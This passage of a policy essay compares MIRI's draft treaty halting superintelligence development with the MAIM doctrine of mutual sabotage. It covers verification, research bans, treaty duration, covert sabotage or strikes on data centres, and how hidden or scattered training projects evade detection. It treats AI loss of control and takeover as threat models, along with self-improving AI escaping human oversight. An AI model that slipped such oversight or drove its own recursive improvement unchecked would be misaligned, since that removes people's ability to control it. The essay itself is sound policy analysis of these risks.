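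Enforcement between the two most important members therefore depends on whether each can credibly threaten the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues say openly that deterrence is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Barring the accused state from voting on inspections would at least let inspectors check a suspicion before it led to an attack.

### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. But they don't think every country has to sign, because a determined coalition led by the United States and China could persuade most of the others and keep the rest from getting the necessary hardware.

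The main incentive to join is access to chips. Members could own large clusters and buy new chips under supervision. The coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members, and would track sales of other advanced chips, including most phone and laptop chips. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could stop that too. Members might also receive security guarantees, while states that refused to join could face sanctions.

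If a state outside the treaty started a forbidden project, members could sabotage or attack it. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The nuclear record is only partly encouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, and North Korea left it and tested one in 2006. Nuclear diplomacy survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence is too many. The AI coalition would start with better control over supply, since so few factories can make the chips. But it could hardly bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and a state outside the treaty will not have promised not to retaliate. The coalition could perhaps do without most countries,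 but it would need the nuclear powers to join or at least acquiesce.

### Policing ideas

The draft's most unusual articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions, but see no alternative if better methods can make up for limited compute. The compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year, a trend that would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need hardly any special hardware.

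The ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

Each government would set up an agency to advise researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations, including former AI laboratories. The list of approved training methods would also help expose forbidden research, since an unfamiliar method in a run submitted for approval would suggest that somebody had been doing it.

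How well this works depends on how many people could make a breakthrough. The few hundred people critical to frontier development would be fairly easy to track, but Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and that millions know the basics. They concede that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The ban could be useful even if it didn't stop everyone. If it slowed the improvement in methods from 3x to 1.3x a year, better methods would take almost 18 years, instead of about four, to weaken the 10²⁴ limit by a factor of 100. Experiments would also become harder to run once inspectors controlled the large clusters.

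American law offers an uncertain precedent for a ban on publishing AI training methods. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing training methods would affect a much larger profession and would probably force the Court to decide. Paying researchers might meet less resistance than punishing them. After the Soviet collapse, an international centre paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers whom a halt would put out of work.

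AI models raise a more urgent problem because they can do research too. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if models became capable enough, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which is much harder to verify. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 suggests that such models now exist. Scher and colleagues still call their plan technically sufficient "if implemented today" in the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, though they add that advances in AI could weaken it. Their claim now looks hard to justify without new rules on what existing models may do.

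### Keeping a halt for decades

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Either Council member could keep the halt in place by refusing to change the treaty.

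Scher and colleagues reject the usual objection to such a long halt, that AI could soon do alignment research itself. They call relying on this an irresponsible gamble because an early AGI may not be able to solve the problem, a more capable one would be more dangerous to build, and researchers would need to know that either was trustworthy or under control before using its answers. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and leaders could still decide later that a shorter halt was enough.

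Few arms treaties last as long as this one might have to. The INF Treaty lasted about 31 years and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 30, and the United States withdrew from both. To have an even chance of lasting 30 years, a treaty must have less than a 2.3 per cent chance of collapsing in any one year.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines, and others could still attack any later project. A superpower that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make racing this way harder, including switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

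A stricter treaty could require destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. That makes their treaty more attractive to sign, but also easier to break.

### The enforcers' power and the benefits forgone

The draft would give two governments a veto over the rules for AI everywhere, access to other countries' researchers, and a claimed right to attack data centres abroad. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse a system that registers chips and tracks scientists. They argue that the present race threatens freedom more, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards.

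This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the only alternative is a race that somebody wins, but it is less convincing to a dissident whose government already tracks scientists for its own purposes. The draft leaves domestic safeguards mostly to each member, and nobody outside the Council could overrule its two founders.

The treaty would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with losses to industry and financial markets, because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. As a rough calculation, a 10 per cent chance of eight billion people dying is 800 million expected deaths. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year as soon as it arrived. A halt that removed the whole risk would then prevent more deaths among people now alive than it allowed only if it lasted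 less than about 27 years. If it removed half of the risk, the limit would be about 13 years.

The assumption about AI's benefits is very generous, and counting future generations would favour a much longer halt. Medical AI would also keep improving under the treaty's exceptions. But the calculation shows that a high risk of extinction does not by itself justify a halt of any length. Supporters also have to show that the extra years would make superintelligence safer.

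### Why a leading state would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead by signing. They may partly overstate this loss, since American companies could keep running the best models they had when the treaty began, and China could not train new ones to match them. The Chinese government might object to that as strongly as the US government would object to halting development.

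Scher and colleagues mainly argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. In the race model discussed earlier, a state that puts the risk of doom at 10 per cent prefers joint restraint to winning alone only if it thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Most people would surely consider extinction much worse than that. It is harder to persuade leaders that the risk is as high as 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most respondents gave a lower chance.

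They also recommend against waiting for better evidence, because a dangerous model might exist before anyone recognised it, and because chips keep spreading. As a compromise, they suggest starting with easy steps such as joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The two governments would then tell each other about data centres and large training runs before accepting limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, although neither side has promised to report its training runs.

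### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states may restrain each other without signing anything. If a state's rival is close to building superintelligence, the rival may lose control of it, or may keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either could threaten the state's survival, so the state has a reason to sabotage the project first. If each great power expects its rivals to do this, racing to build superintelligence is no longer worthwhile. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

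Sabotage could begin quietly, with hackers or insiders spoiling a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack the project's computers and finally bomb the data centre or its power supply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that this would slow both sides, so MAIM differs from a plan to win by holding back a rival.

MAIM's great attraction is that a state need not trust anyone or wait for a treaty. AI could also keep improving until rivals found it intolerable, so the world would forgo fewer benefits than under MIRI's draft. But for MAIM to work, a state would have to know about a dangerous project, recognise the danger in time and be able to stop the work, and its rival would have to believe that it could do all this.

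The two-state game shows roughly how reliable the threat of sabotage must be. Suppose that racing alone is worth 10, joint restraint is worth 3, and a state gets 0 if rivals sabotage its project in time. If they succeed with probability *d*, racing is worth 10(1 − *d*) on average, so restraint is at least as good as racing once *d* reaches 70 per cent. That is a little below the 78 per cent needed when the only penalty was a return to the race. But *d* is now the chance that rivals both find the project and disable it. A state that could find 80 per cent of projects and disable 80 per cent of those would stop only 64 per cent, too few to deter racing.

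### Hidden and scattered projects

MAIM fails against a hidden project because states can't sabotage a project they haven't found. This is the main criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state that expects sabotage also has a strong reason to hide its work, so the threat may push projects into secrecy, where it is least effective.

Scattering a project also makes it harder to sabotage. Suppose a training run is spread over ten sites and can continue as long as five survive. If a rival has a 40 per cent chance of finding and disabling each site, independently of the others, it has only a 17 per cent chance of disabling the six it needs to stop the run. Treaty inspectors with the same chance of finding each site would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, which can be enough to prove a violation and start a wider search.

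Destroying buildings may also gain little time, because the researchers still know their methods and the owner may have copies of a finished model elsewhere.

Owners can protect their projects as well. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security against thieves and terrorists could have this effect even if nobody intended it.

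### The dispute over red lines

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI systems become more capable gradually. A state may therefore start a war over a harmless project if it strikes early, or act too late if it waits for proof.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives one researcher's view rather than the institute's, concludes that MAIM as proposed does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. It compares the plan with Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Both plans assume that others can see dangerous progress and stop it in time, but Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement to define in advance what was forbidden.

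Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They think states are likely to attempt sabotage anyway, and want measures that make it less likely to escalate out of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* had suggested announcing in advance how a response would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

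Critics also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. The AI Frontiers essay argues that security officials will understand the stakes, and that alarm will be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. Even allies would then have reason to fear a loss of control.

A ban on such a recursion would be a more precise red line than a ban on "superintelligence", but AI companies are approaching it gradually. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was contributing at the company. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement using spies, and then decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that states will consider sabotage, but it doesn't follow that those states' threats will be clear and timely enough to deter.

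Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, treats the deterrence argument as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks or strikes on chips and power supplies to stop rivals from building superintelligence. Deterrence can fail even if this forecast is right, because a state that expects an attack may think it can finish building superintelligence before the attack comes.

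### Information and the risk of war

| | MIRI's draft treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What rivals need to know** | Where the chips are and what they are computing | How close a project is to superintelligence, and what to attack |
| **Main sources** | Registers, inspectors and spies | Mostly spies |
| **First response to suspicion** | Questions, then an inspection | Probably covert sabotage |
| **Likeliest route to war** | A strike on a state that refuses to join or admit inspectors | A strike on uncertain evidence, or retaliation for one |

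The treaty requires far more information than MAIM does, but much of it is easier to judge. An inspector can count the chips in a building, whereas a spy under MAIM has to estimate what a rival's unfinished model will be able to do.

False alarms are also more dangerous under MAIM. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one power wrongly suspects another of a dangerous project. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64 per cent. An inspection could settle most of these cases. Without inspections, if one false alarm in ten led to a physical attack, the chance of at least one attack on an innocent project in that time would be nearly 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but inspections would still lower the risk under other plausible figures.

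The treaty carries its own risk of war, since it authorises attacks on states that never accepted it and lets the United States and China block inspections of their own territory. It also gives each of the two countries a list of the other's data centres. Coe and Vaynman would see this as the kind of leak that makes states refuse inspectors. Scher and colleagues regard it partly as an advantage, because chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. The list would therefore supply some of the information that MAIM lacks, but only if both countries first agreed to let inspectors in.
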